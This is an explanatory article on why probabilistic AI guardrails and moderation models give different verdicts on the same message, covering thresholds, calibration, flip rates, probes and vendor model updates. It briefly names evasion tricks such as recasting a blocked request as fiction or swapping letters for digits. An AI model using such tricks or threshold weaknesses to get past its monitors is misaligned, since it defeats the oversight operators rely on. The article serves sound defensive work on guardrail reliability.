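# Why an AI guardrail changes its verdict on the same message: model updates, temperature, system prompts and context

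## What is a probabilistic guardrail, and how does it reach a verdict?

A guardrail is a filter outside an AI model that checks the text going into or coming out of the model, and allows, blocks or reroutes it. This model is called the protected model, and is usually a large language model running a chat assistant or an agent. An input guardrail checks the user's message before the protected model answers, and an output guardrail checks the answer before the user gets it.

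A probabilistic guardrail is a statistical model trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable text. For each new message, it produces a number between 0 and 1, or a word that it picks using such numbers. It handles unanticipated phrasing far better than a guardrail that is just a list of forbidden words. But a word list gives the same result for the same text until somebody edits it, while a probabilistic guardrail can pass a message one day and reject it the next, because the numbers depend on more than the message.

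### From text to action

Suppose a customer asks a clothing shop's chat assistant, "How do people get the security tags off clothes?" The customer may have paid for a coat whose tag the cashier forgot to remove, or may be planning to steal one. OpenAI's documentation for its moderation service gives "how to shoplift" as a phrase that belongs in its "illicit" category. The question about tags is similar, but it doesn't explicitly ask how to steal.

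Before any model runs, software assembles the text that the guardrail will read, and products differ considerably in what they include. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, the manual for a gateway that passes requests to language models, describes a guardrail that receives only the text of the last user message, without earlier turns, tool calls or the protected model's system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every message). The template for Llama Guard 4, in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, can include the whole conversation, with an instruction to assess only the last message. Llama Guard 4 can therefore receive a sentence the customer wrote two turns earlier, such as "I paid for this coat and the tag is still on", but the Databricks guardrail cannot.

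From the assembled text the model computes a score, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more likely the message is to break the policy. Say the question about tags scores 0.48. The operator has fixed a threshold, and a score at or above it counts as a violation. Writing $s(x)$ for the score of message $x$ and $\tau$ for the threshold, the verdict is

$$
\text{verdict}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{block} & \text{if } s(x)\ge\tau\\ \text{allow} & \text{if } s(x)<\tau\end{cases}
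$$

With a threshold of 0.5 the customer gets an answer. With a threshold of 0.45 the same customer, asking the same thing of the same model, gets an error. (Whether 0.48 also means that 48 in 100 such messages really break the policy is a matter of calibration, the agreement between scores and observed frequencies. The rule above works the same way whether or not the scores have that property.)

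An action follows the verdict. On the Databricks gateway, a blocking guardrail ends the request with an error message, while a sanitising guardrail rewrites the text, for example by replacing an email address with a placeholder before it reaches the protected model. Operators can also run a guardrail in log mode, which records the result without enforcing it. OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic blocking decisions, and lists human review among the uses. So a user may notice a change when only the action has changed and the score and verdict are the same.

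### Three designs

A hosted moderation service is the simplest design to use. The application sends text to the vendor and gets scores back. OpenAI's service returns a score and a true-or-false flag for each of 13 categories, plus one overall flag. In the documentation's example, a still from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8. An application can follow the vendor's flags, which means accepting the vendor's rule for turning scores into flags. It can also set its own thresholds on the category scores, but OpenAI warns that the model behind the service will keep changing and that such thresholds "may need recalibration over time".

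A guardrail that produces thirteen category scores still has to combine them into one verdict. When comparing moderation services in *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) used the highest category score as the overall score. Under that rule, a message is flagged if any one score crosses the threshold, so a small change in one score can change the verdict even if the other twelve stay the same.

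Llama Guard itself, which Inan and colleagues built at Meta, has a different design. It is a language model that generates its verdict as text. Its input contains a numbered list of forbidden categories, a statement of whose messages to assess, the conversation, and the required output format. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and follows "unsafe" with a line naming the violated categories. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant replies "Go to the zoo, steal one." Llama Guard labels the question "safe" and the reply "unsafe", with criminal planning as the violated category. Because the categories are ordinary text in the input, an operator can rewrite them without retraining the model.

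A score lies underneath the word. At each step a language model assigns a raw number, a logit, to every token (word or piece of a word) that could come next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, obtain the score by keeping only the logits of the two label tokens and normalising over that pair:

$$
s=\frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}+e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}
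$$

Here $z_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $z_{\text{safe}}$ are the logits of the two labels. Other guard models use other pairs, such as "harmful" and "unharmful" or "yes" and "no", and the formula stays the same. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}$ gives

$$
s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}}-z_{\text{safe}})}},\qquad \log\frac{s}{1-s}=z_{\text{unsafe}}-z_{\text{safe}}
$$

so only the gap between the two logits matters, and that gap is the score's log-odds. Equal logits give 0.5. In the sample code on Google's *shieldgemma-2b* page, which applies the same calculation to the tokens "Yes" and "No", the printed score is 0.731, which is what a gap of exactly 1 in favour of "Yes" produces. For the question about security tags, a lead of 0.08 for "safe" is enough to give 0.48.

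Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* model card takes the probability of the first generated token as the "unsafe" score, without normalising over the pair of labels. The two methods agree closely when the labels hold nearly all of the probability, but differ when the model puts much of it on a third token, because normalising over the pair discards that information.

Many deployments never compute the score and use the generated word as the verdict. Mozilla.ai's guardrail library uses either method, depending on the model. According to its *ShieldGemma* page, the library passes a message when the score is below a threshold, 0.5 by default, while its *Llama Guard* page describes parsing the written verdict and leaving the score field empty. A deployment that uses the word still has an implicit threshold, which is 0.5 if the model always outputs the likelier of the two labels.

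A general-purpose language model can do the same job if it is given a policy, a set of written rules to apply. On the Databricks gateway, the operator picks a model and either writes the policy or uses a built-in one that Databricks maintains. The model must return a true-or-false field called "flagged" and may add a confidence between 0 and 1. The model writes this confidence as text, rather than software reading it from the logits. The gateway blocks any message with "flagged" set to true, whether the confidence is 0.51 or 0.99. An operator who wants a more lenient guardrail has no threshold to adjust and must reword the policy or change the model.

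The third design does without a separate reader of the text. While a language model processes a message, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, the activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In the simplest version the probe multiplies each token's activations by a set of learned weights and averages the results over the message. Adding a constant $b$ and squeezing the total into the range from 0 to 1 gives the score:

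$$
s=\sigma\big(f(X)+b\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}
$$

where $X$ holds the activations from one middle layer and $f(X)$ is the average. A threshold then works as it does anywhere else. The attraction is cost, since the protected model computes the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues put their best probes at more than 10,000 times cheaper than language-model classifiers of similar accuracy, and their findings fed into probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

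Kramár and colleagues also tested a probe in a cascade with two thresholds. Messages that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one count as violations, and a language model judges the rest. The cascade sent fewer than a tenth of messages to the language model and missed a smaller share of attacks than the language model did when it judged every message, though the error bars were wide. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a similar system, in which a probe on the internal activations of Claude, the company's language model, screens all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In such systems, the verdict on a borderline message can change because the probe's score changed, because the second model's answer changed, or because the probe's score crossed a threshold and a different model now decides.

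### Guard models in use in 2026

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* is a current comparison that gives a fair picture of the field. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, produced it in partnership with NVIDIA, whose Nemotron guard models are among those tested, but says it conducted the analysis independently. The other specialist models are Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 4, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard, IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The comparison also includes OpenAI's hosted moderation service and two general gpt-oss models with a classifier prompt that Artificial Analysis wrote.

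Each guardrail classified the same 7,232 user prompts, and the testers reduced every answer to "safe" or "unsafe". The list covers guardrails that developers can readily run, not necessarily those most products use. It contains no probes, which need access to the protected model's internals.

### Errors, flips and noise

A false positive occurs when a guardrail blocks an acceptable message, as when the customer with the paid-for coat gets an error. A false negative occurs when it passes a message that breaks the policy. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that the guardrail blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of violations that it lets through. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate, or leaves either one unchanged. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless every violation scores higher than every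 acceptable message.

The right threshold therefore depends on which error does more harm. Artificial Analysis suggests leaning permissive for consumer chat and restrictive for clinical tools or child safety. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of both error rates, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic unrelated to cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper behind Anthropic's cascade, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, or one refusal in 2,000.

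Error rates describe one configuration at a time. Comparing two takes another vocabulary. A flip is a different verdict on the same message under two configurations or in two runs. It is a negative flip if the verdict went from correct to wrong, and a positive flip if it went from wrong to correct. The flip rate is the share of a fixed set of $N$ messages whose verdicts differ between configurations $A$ and $B$:

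$$
\text{flip rate}(A,B)=\frac{\text{number of messages } x_i \text{ with } v_A(x_i)\ne v_B(x_i)}{N}
$$

where $v_A(x_i)$ is the verdict on message $x_i$ under $A$.

A guardrail's error rate can stay the same even when many of its verdicts flip. Suppose the old and new versions of a guardrail each make 40 mistakes on the same 1,000 test messages, an error rate of 4%. If the new version corrects 30 of the old mistakes but makes 30 new ones, 60 verdicts have flipped, a rate of 6%, and 30 messages that used to get the right verdict now get the wrong one.

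Counting negative flips requires a label giving the correct verdict for every message, whereas counting all flips does not. Two careful reviewers may well disagree on the label for a message such as the question about tags. A small shift in score is most likely to change the verdict on borderline messages like this one, so reviewers have the most trouble labeling the messages that matter most.

Some verdicts flip even when nobody has changed anything. The flip rate between two runs of the same configuration on the same messages measures this run-to-run noise. A guardrail that draws its verdict word at random will produce some flips, and infrastructure problems can add more. For example, the Databricks gateway blocks a request whenever a guardrail call fails or times out, after at most two attempts of 15 seconds each, so a slow server can turn an allowed message into a blocked one. The error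 code shows the cause, but a count of blocked requests would still include it as a flip.

### What counts as drift

Verdict drift is a change in the verdicts on fixed messages that exceeds run-to-run noise and follows a change in the guardrail or its inputs. If two runs of the old configuration differ on 10 messages in 1,000, then 12 differences between the old and new configurations leave little to explain, but 60 would need an explanation. The messages also have to stay fixed, because several other things can make a guardrail appear to have drifted.

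A guardrail's block rate can rise because the traffic has changed. Before a holiday, for example, a shop's AI assistant gets more questions about security tags, and the share of blocked messages climbs from 2% to 3%. The guardrail may still be giving each message the verdict it would have given a month earlier. Rerunning a fixed set of old messages shows whether its verdicts have changed, which the block rate alone can't show.

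A deliberate policy change is also supposed to produce flips. If the shop decides that its assistant must not discuss security tags at all, the verdict on the customer's question changes from "allow" to "block" because the right answer has changed. But if the reworded policy also causes the guardrail to start blocking questions about price tags, those unintended flips count as drift.

Evasion is a separate problem, in which someone alters a blocked message until it passes. A thief might recast a question as a scene in a novel, or swap letters for digits. Because the version that passes is a different message, the verdict hasn't flipped, and the guardrail may be working exactly as it did before. Evasion is still a real weakness, and Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do little against attackers who adapt. Fixing it requires a more robust filter, which comparing two configurations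 of the old one won't provide.

Four changes account for the drift in verdicts, and each acts at a different point between text and verdict. Updating the guardrail's model changes how it turns text into a score. If the guardrail uses a probe, updating the protected model also changes the score, because the activations change even if the probe doesn't. Sampling temperature, the setting that divides the logits before the model draws its next token, affects a guardrail that takes its verdict from the word the model writes. It doesn't affect a score that software computes directly from the original logits, unless the model first writes out some reasoning, because those logits then depend on the sampled text. Revising the system prompt or policy text changes the instructions the model reads before the message. Changing the context, meaning earlier turns, retrieved documents and tool outputs, changes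 what the model reads along with the message, provided that the software passes it on. None of the four changes moves the threshold, and whether the verdict on a particular message flips depends on how close its score was to that threshold.

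## Why does a small change in score flip some verdicts and not others?

The customer's question about security tags scored 0.48 against a threshold of 0.5, so a change that adds 0.03 turns "allow" into "block". The same increase leaves a message that scored 0.10 well below the threshold, and its verdict stays "allow".

Log-odds are a better unit for such shifts than the scores, because they don't bunch up near 0 and 1. Write $\ell(s)=\log\frac{s}{1-s}$ for the log-odds of a score $s$, and suppose that a change adds the same amount $\delta>0$ to the log-odds of every message. The messages that flip from "allow" to "block" are exactly those with

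$$
\ell(\tau)-\delta\;\le\;\ell(s)\;<\;\ell(\tau)
$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 has log-odds of 0. If an update adds 0.4, every message with log-odds between −0.4 and 0 becomes blocked, which means every message that used to score between 0.40 and 0.50. The question about tags goes from 0.48 to 0.58 and flips. A message at 0.39 stops just short, at 0.49, and one at 0.10 only reaches 0.14.

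The number of new blocks depends on what share of messages falls in that band. If 0.3% of a million daily messages do, the update causes 3,000 new blocks a day. If only 0.01% do, the same update causes 100, and the operator may never hear about it.

Some of the 3,000 blocks are correct. If the old scores were calibrated and averaged 0.45 in the band, the update produced about 1,350 positive flips, where the message broke the policy, and 1,650 negative flips, where it didn't.

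A real update will shift different messages by different amounts, and a message's verdict flips if its shift covers the distance to the threshold. The question about tags needs a shift of only 0.08, while a message at 0.02 needs one of 3.9. A downward shift can also release a blocked message.

An operator who doesn't know the threshold can't do this arithmetic. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes an image that OpenAI's moderation service flagged for violence at a score of 0.35. Another user infers that the service's thresholds are unpublished and differ from 0.50. OpenAI doesn't state this in the thread, but if a simple threshold produced the flag, the one for violence can't have been 0.5.

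### Rescaling and reordering

Suppose five customers write to the shop's assistant, and the guardrail blocks at a score of 0.5. The table gives the old scores and the results of two possible updates. One adds 0.4 to each message's log-odds, and the other changes how the messages rank by score.

| Message | Old score | After a uniform shift | After a reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you sell gift cards? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
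| Can I return a coat without the receipt? | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| How do people get the security tags off clothes? | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Which of your shops have no alarm at the door? | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| How do I walk out with a coat without paying? | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The uniform shift flips the verdict on the question about tags. The operator can undo this by raising the threshold to about 0.599, the score whose log-odds are 0.4. This restores the old verdicts on all five messages and on every other message the shop receives. Adjusting the threshold also works for any other change that keeps the scores in the same order.

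The reordering is worse, although it flips only the verdict on the question about the receipt, because no threshold now gives the right verdict on both that question and the one about alarms. The receipt question now scores 0.62, above the alarm question at 0.55, so any threshold low enough to block the alarm question also blocks the receipt question. The operator has to either block the customer with the coat or let both questions through.

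A new threshold can restore all the old verdicts if every message that the old guardrail blocked still scores higher than every message it allowed. The order within each group does not matter. An operator can check whether the groups are still separate on a fixed set of messages by comparing the lowest new score in the old "block" group with the highest new score in the old "allow" group. On a large set, the two groups will probably overlap a little after any real update, and a new threshold will then correct only part of the drift.

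### Equal totals can conceal flips

Many operators track how many messages a guardrail blocks, but that number can stay the same while individual verdicts change. If a guardrail blocks 50 messages in a test set both before and after an update, the update may have released 10 of the original 50 and blocked 10 others, for 20 flips in all. Based on the two counts alone, the number of flips could be anywhere from 0 to 100.

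Error rates also don't show how many verdicts flipped, as the earlier example of two versions with 40 mistakes each showed. Machine-learning researchers call the flip rate between two successively trained models "churn", and *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a model with 90% accuracy whose successor has 91%. The two differ on only 1% of cases if the new model keeps everything the old one got right, but on 19% if their mistakes fall on entirely different cases. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) shows that churn can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. The two versions with 40 mistakes each in 1,000 messages disagreed on 6%, but could have disagreed on up to 8%. Finding the actual rate requires comparing their verdicts message by message.

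### Calibration

The split of the 3,000 new blocks into 1,350 and 1,650 assumed calibration: of messages scored around 0.45, about 45% break the policy. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this ideal. It usually starts from the model's confidence, the probability of the label it chose. A message with a score of 0.9 gets the label "unsafe" with confidence 0.9, and a message with a score of 0.1 gets "safe" with the same confidence. The tester sorts the $N$ verdicts into $M$ bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

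$$
\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|
$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of verdicts in bin $m$. Say a guardrail gives 100 verdicts with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 80 are right, and another 100 with an average confidence of 0.60, of which 55 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 10%. The guardrail is overconfident because its confidence exceeds its accuracy in both bins.

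A low ECE doesn't make a guardrail useful. If half of all messages break the policy, a model that scores every message 0.5 has an ECE of zero but can't distinguish the messages that break the policy from those that don't.

Liu and colleagues, whose method of reading a score from two logits is described above, measured the ECE of nine guard models on twelve public benchmarks in a study released in 2024 and published in 2025. All nine models judged responses, and six also judged users' prompts: three versions of Llama Guard, two Aegis guards from NVIDIA, and WildGuard. The study left out hosted moderation services because their scores can't simply be read as probabilities. The newest Llama Guard it tested is version 3, so the results are now mostly out of date.

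Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for Llama Guard 1 on prompts, and from 11.4% to 28.0% on responses. On WildGuard's own test prompts, most verdicts from Llama Guard 1, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 0.9, so most scores were above 0.9 or below 0.1. The paper's main finding is that guard models tend to be overconfident, though its appendix lists both Aegis guards and MD-Judge as exceptions among the nine.

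The three versions of Llama Guard make an instructive series:

| ECE measured by Liu and colleagues | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench prompts | 68.1% | 30.3% | 8.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation prompts | 9.0% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| Average of seven prompt sets | 28.5% | 22.9% | 16.1% |
| Average of four response sets | 22.7% | 23.2% | 24.0% |

Much of the drop in calibration error from 68.1% to 8.8% on the same HarmBench prompts may have come from later versions catching more harmful prompts. The set has 239 harmful prompts and no safe ones, so a guard that confidently blocked everything would score close to zero. An error of 68.1% can hardly arise unless a guard confidently labels many harmful prompts "safe". On OpenAI's prompts and on responses, calibration got slightly worse from version to version.

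Calibration error also depended on the material. When Liu and colleagues tested guards on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety measures, ECE on the prompts ranged from 34.9% to 69.3%. The lowest figure was for WildGuard, which classified those prompts very well. On responses to jailbreaks, Llama Guard 1 had an ECE of 10.5% for text written by Meta's Llama 2 and 49.4% for text written by a model called Solar. Those two groups contained only 69 and 45 responses, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a single calibration figure for a guard clearly won't apply to all traffic.

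### Newer guard models

Calibration hasn't obviously improved since then. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared twelve released guard models with their own, LLaDA-Guard, on seven datasets. Average ECE was 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 10.9% for WildGuard, 12.7% for the newer Llama Guard 4 and 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, 8.8%, but its developers ran the test.

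These averages don't show that guards have improved since the earlier study, which reported 14.4% to 28.5%, because the two studies' figures may not be comparable. Both teams tested Llama Guard 3 on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless ones with alarming words, but Liu and colleagues got an ECE of 13.9% and Lek and colleagues got 7.7%. Differences in prompt templates or binning could explain the gap, so comparisons within one paper are safer.

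General-purpose models seem to be less well calibrated than specialised guards. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) asked six general-purpose models to flag or pass items from seven safety benchmarks, and compared them with four guard models on six of those benchmarks. The guards' expected calibration error averaged 13% on benchmarks with no documented overlap with their training data, against 20.5% for the general models. This matters for products like the Databricks gateway, which rely on a general model.

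A guard can rank messages well without being well calibrated. In the comparison by Lek and colleagues, the largest Qwen3Guard was the best of all thirteen at ranking violations above acceptable messages, despite its mediocre ECE. Because the ranking test uses graded scores, this result also strongly suggests that the logits behind Qwen3Guard's labels are informative. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a rival guard with an adjustable threshold, disputes this. It claims that Qwen3Guard can't offer such a threshold because it writes a label and the logits behind the label mean little.

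### What overconfidence does to a threshold

Suppose that of 1,000 messages, 945 score below 0.1, 47 score above 0.9, and 8 score in between, including 3 between 0.5 and 0.9. If the operator raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 to reduce complaints about false positives, only those 3 messages get a different verdict, and the complaints continue.

Guardrails that write out their reasoning before the verdict are especially prone to polarised scores, which sit close to 0 or 1. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from one such guardrail, which judges text and images, were at 0 or 1. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) measured how much polarised scores worsen detection. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to detect unsafe text. With reasoning and a threshold of 0.5, it caught 76.9% of violations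 but flagged 15.3% of safe messages. When they raised the threshold until it flagged at most 1% of safe messages, it caught 13.8% of violations. Without reasoning, it caught 40.0% at the same 1% limit.

The false positives had scores as extreme as those of the correctly blocked messages. In one example, the model gave a harmless message a 9% probability of being "unsafe" when it began to reason and 99% when it finished. Raising the threshold enough to remove an error like that would also let through many real violations.

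Some guards are highly sensitive to the threshold. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark of safety in Southeast Asian languages and cultures, reports that the F1 scores of ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 peaked at a threshold near 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of blocks that are correct. Changing the threshold barely affected Gemma 3 27B, a general model.

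Lek and colleagues' results for the smallest ShieldGemma fit this pattern. On one set of responses it ranked violations well, scoring 91 out of 100 on their ranking measure, but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was only 26. Most violations apparently scored higher than the acceptable responses but still below 0.5. So an operator can't assume that no scores fall in the middle of the scale. A histogram of scores on the operator's own traffic shows whether moving the threshold would change any verdicts and how many a small shift in score would flip.

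### Temperature scaling

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant $T$:

$$
s_T=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell(s)/T}}
$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a $T$ below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. With $T=3$, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82, while 0.48 becomes 0.49. The operator chooses the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled messages, then uses it for all later messages.

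Temperature scaling corrects scores that the model has already produced. Like sampling temperature, it divides the scores by a number called the temperature, but it involves no random draw. An operator can't calibrate a guardrail by changing the temperature setting in a request to a language model.

The correction can greatly reduce expected calibration error (ECE). Hu fitted one $T$ for each general-purpose model on half of the items and tested it on the other half. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The fitted values ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, a sign of severe overconfidence. For Na's own guard, which gives a score without reasoning, ECE fell from 4.3% to 1.5%.

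Liu and colleagues had much less success. Temperature scaling reduced the average ECE on prompts from 28.5% to 26.3% for Llama Guard 1, left Llama Guard 3 at 16.1%, and made MD-Judge worse on responses. The likeliest reason for the difference is that they fitted $T$ on XSTest and applied it to all the other datasets, whereas Hu fitted and tested on the same mixture. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues fitted $T$ on 100 examples from the same source as the test messages and got better results. (They also tried contextual calibration, which corrects for a guard's leaning on a blank input and, unlike temperature scaling, can change which label wins.)

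Temperature scaling only rescales the log-odds, so it can't repair a change in the order of messages' scores. With a threshold of 0.5, it changes no verdicts, because log-odds of 0 stay 0. At any other threshold, it can flip some. If an operator blocks at 0.9 and introduces $T=3$, a message that scored 0.95 now scores 0.73 and passes. To keep the old verdicts, the operator has to rescale the threshold with the same formula, from 0.9 to 0.68.

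### Why a score near 1 can still flip

A message with a score of 0.999 has log-odds of 6.9, so a shift of 0.4 won't flip its verdict. But if the guardrail is overconfident, its shifts may be inflated too. Suppose that dividing the log-odds by $T=5$ corrects the overconfidence. The corrected log-odds are then 1.4, equivalent to a score of 0.80. An update that lowers the corrected log-odds by 1.5 lowers the raw ones by 7.5, so the verdict flips on either scale. Whether a verdict flips depends on how far the score is from the threshold relative to the size of the guardrail's actual shifts. A single score doesn't show how large those shifts are.

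A few words can change a raw score a lot. Lek and colleagues fed XSTest prompts to guard models a tenth at a time and recalculated the score at each step. Conventional guards' scores often jumped from low to near-certainty when a suspicious fragment such as "credit card details" appeared. A score that depends on a few words may fall just as abruptly if a new version of the model treats those words differently, though this experiment didn't compare versions.

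Na's test of the reasoning guardrail shows more directly that extreme scores don't guarantee stable verdicts. Although 99.8% of its scores were at the extremes, the guardrail changed 2.5% of its verdicts on text when Na had it write its reasoning again from scratch.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, studied a toxicity classifier that, like a probe, reads numbers from inside a language model. They added noise to those numbers to imitate a model update. The classifier's ability to separate toxic from harmless comments fell to chance, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. They warn that real updates may behave differently from this artificial noise. The study therefore shows that a broken classifier can remain confident, but not how often updates break one.

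Comparing two models may be a better way to find the fragile verdicts. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) tested ways to predict which results would flip after retraining, using eight chemistry datasets. On every dataset, disagreement between two trained models identified the flips better than one model's own uncertainty did. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on guardrails, but the method is easy to apply to them by running the old and new versions on the same messages and looking at those where the verdicts differ.

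## What happens when a vendor updates the model?

A vendor can replace the model a guardrail uses to judge messages, and any message may then get a new score. The protected model can also change while the guardrail stays the same. The effect then depends on the guardrail's input. A filter whose only input is the text of the question about security tags will give it the same score as before. A probe uses the protected model's activations, so its score will probably change.

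### OpenAI's moderation service since 2022

OpenAI launched its moderation service in 2022 and has changed the model behind it more than once. Developers could once choose between two model names, "text-moderation-latest" and "text-moderation-stable". In *Moderation Model Changed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer quotes a notice that the company sent on 24 August, probably in 2023. OpenAI wrote that it would update "latest" the next day, with "improved performance across all categories", while "stable" would not change "at this time". Developers didn't need to do anything, but they could switch to "stable" if they preferred a static version.

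The developer had never named a model in any request and asked what would happen. Another forum member answered that the requests would go to a new model and suggested checking for false positives. If that was right, leaving out the name had the same effect as choosing "latest". Checking was good advice, but one day is a short time to rerun a few thousand stored messages and choose new thresholds.

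Applications that set their own thresholds were most at risk. After a later text-moderation model came out, developers on the forum reported that it scaled its scores differently, and one was puzzled by how low they were. These reports were impressions rather than measurements. If a new model lowered the log-odds of every message by 1, a message that used to score 0.60 would score 0.36, and an application that blocks at 0.5 would let it through. OpenAI can lower its thresholds on the same day, so verdicts may not change in an application that relies on OpenAI's flags.

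In September 2024 OpenAI introduced a successor to this line of models, "omni-moderation-latest", which it built on GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) compares it with the older text-moderation-007. The new model accepts images as well as text and adds two categories to the existing eleven. One of them, "illicit", covers phrases like "how to shoplift". The question about security tags did not clearly fit any of the old categories, which covered harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence.

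The extra categories matter to any application that uses the highest category score as its overall score, as Inan and colleagues did when they compared moderation services. Adding a category can raise that score but can't lower it. If the other eleven scores had stayed the same, the upgrade could only have added blocks for such an application. A shop, for example, would have seen them on questions about theft.

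The change was also uneven across languages. On OpenAI's internal test in 40 languages, the new model improved on the old one by 42%, and by a factor of 6.4 in Telugu. OpenAI measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when a model ranks violations above acceptable messages. To improve that much in Telugu, the new model must have ranked many messages in a different order, so adjusting the threshold would not restore all the old verdicts. Results improved in 98% of the languages, presumably 39 of the 40. In the remaining language, the update may have changed some verdicts without improving results overall.

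OpenAI also promised better-calibrated scores that would "more accurately represent the probability" of a violation and be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". That should help an operator who set a threshold of 0.7 because a 70% chance of a violation seems a reasonable cutoff for blocking. If both the old and new models are calibrated, 0.7 means the same thing before and after an upgrade.

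Individual verdicts can still flip after an update, even if both the old and new models are perfectly calibrated. For example, if half of 100 messages break the policy, an old model that can't tell them apart is perfectly calibrated when it scores them all 0.5. A better model is also perfectly calibrated if it gives a score of 0.9 to 50 messages, 45 of which are violations, and a score of 0.1 to the other 50, 5 of which are violations. With a threshold of 0.7, the old model blocks nothing and the new one blocks 50 messages, 5 of them wrongly.

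So OpenAI's promise of consistency is compatible with its warning to developers, still in place in August 2026, that policies built on category scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model. The upgrades may have been less frequent than "continuously" suggests, since OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), dated 2 June, still describes the September 2024 release as the service's model, 20 months later.

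That document also gives an AUPRC for each category on text at release, ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, with 0.747 for "illicit". When a model ranks messages less well, violations and acceptable messages are more mixed together, and its successor has more of them to reorder. A shop that relies on the "illicit" score might therefore see more verdicts change at the next upgrade than a site that filters sexual content. This is only a rough guide, because AUPRC also depends on how common violations are in each category's test set.

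### Aliases, pinned versions and retirement dates

The name "omni-moderation-latest" is an alias, which the vendor can point at a different model without the customer changing any code. A pinned version, such as "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", is an identifier that the vendor promises not to repoint, and it usually contains a date. Both names may lead to the same model for months. After an upgrade, requests that use the alias go to the new model, while those that use the pinned version still go to the old one.

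"Stable" was apparently also an alias, though one updated more slowly, since OpenAI promised only that it would not change "at this time". All the sample code in OpenAI's moderation guide uses "omni-moderation-latest", so a developer who copies an example gets automatic upgrades, perhaps without noticing.

Some developers are better off accepting the vendor's updates. An application that follows the vendor's flags and has never tuned a threshold gets more accurate moderation without extra work. A pinned guardrail keeps missing the same kinds of content, and people who want to get around it have more time to find out what it misses. Pinning makes most sense for operators who have set thresholds using their own traffic, or who must be able to explain later why a message was blocked on a particular day.

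A guardrail can change even when its model is pinned. OpenAI's flags depend on thresholds as well as scores, and OpenAI could change the thresholds without changing the model or its name. Databricks could likewise reword the built-in policies on its gateway. The software that assembles the input can change too. If a library update adds the previous turn of the conversation, the same model will receive different text.

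An operator who runs an open-weight guard such as Llama Guard on the company's own servers has more control, because nobody else can replace the file. The operator still has to decide when to move to a newer version, and newer isn't better in every respect. Liu and colleagues found that successive versions of Llama Guard became better calibrated on prompts but slightly worse on responses.

Vendors also retire hosted models. When that happens, an operator whose guardrail consists of a general-purpose language model and a written policy has to find a replacement model. GitHub's *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026) gives 5 June 2026 as the deprecation date for both models in Copilot, a coding assistant that offers models from several companies, and suggests GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex as alternatives. One version of GPT-5.2 has the date 11 December 2025 in its name, so it was less than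 six months old when Copilot deprecated the model.

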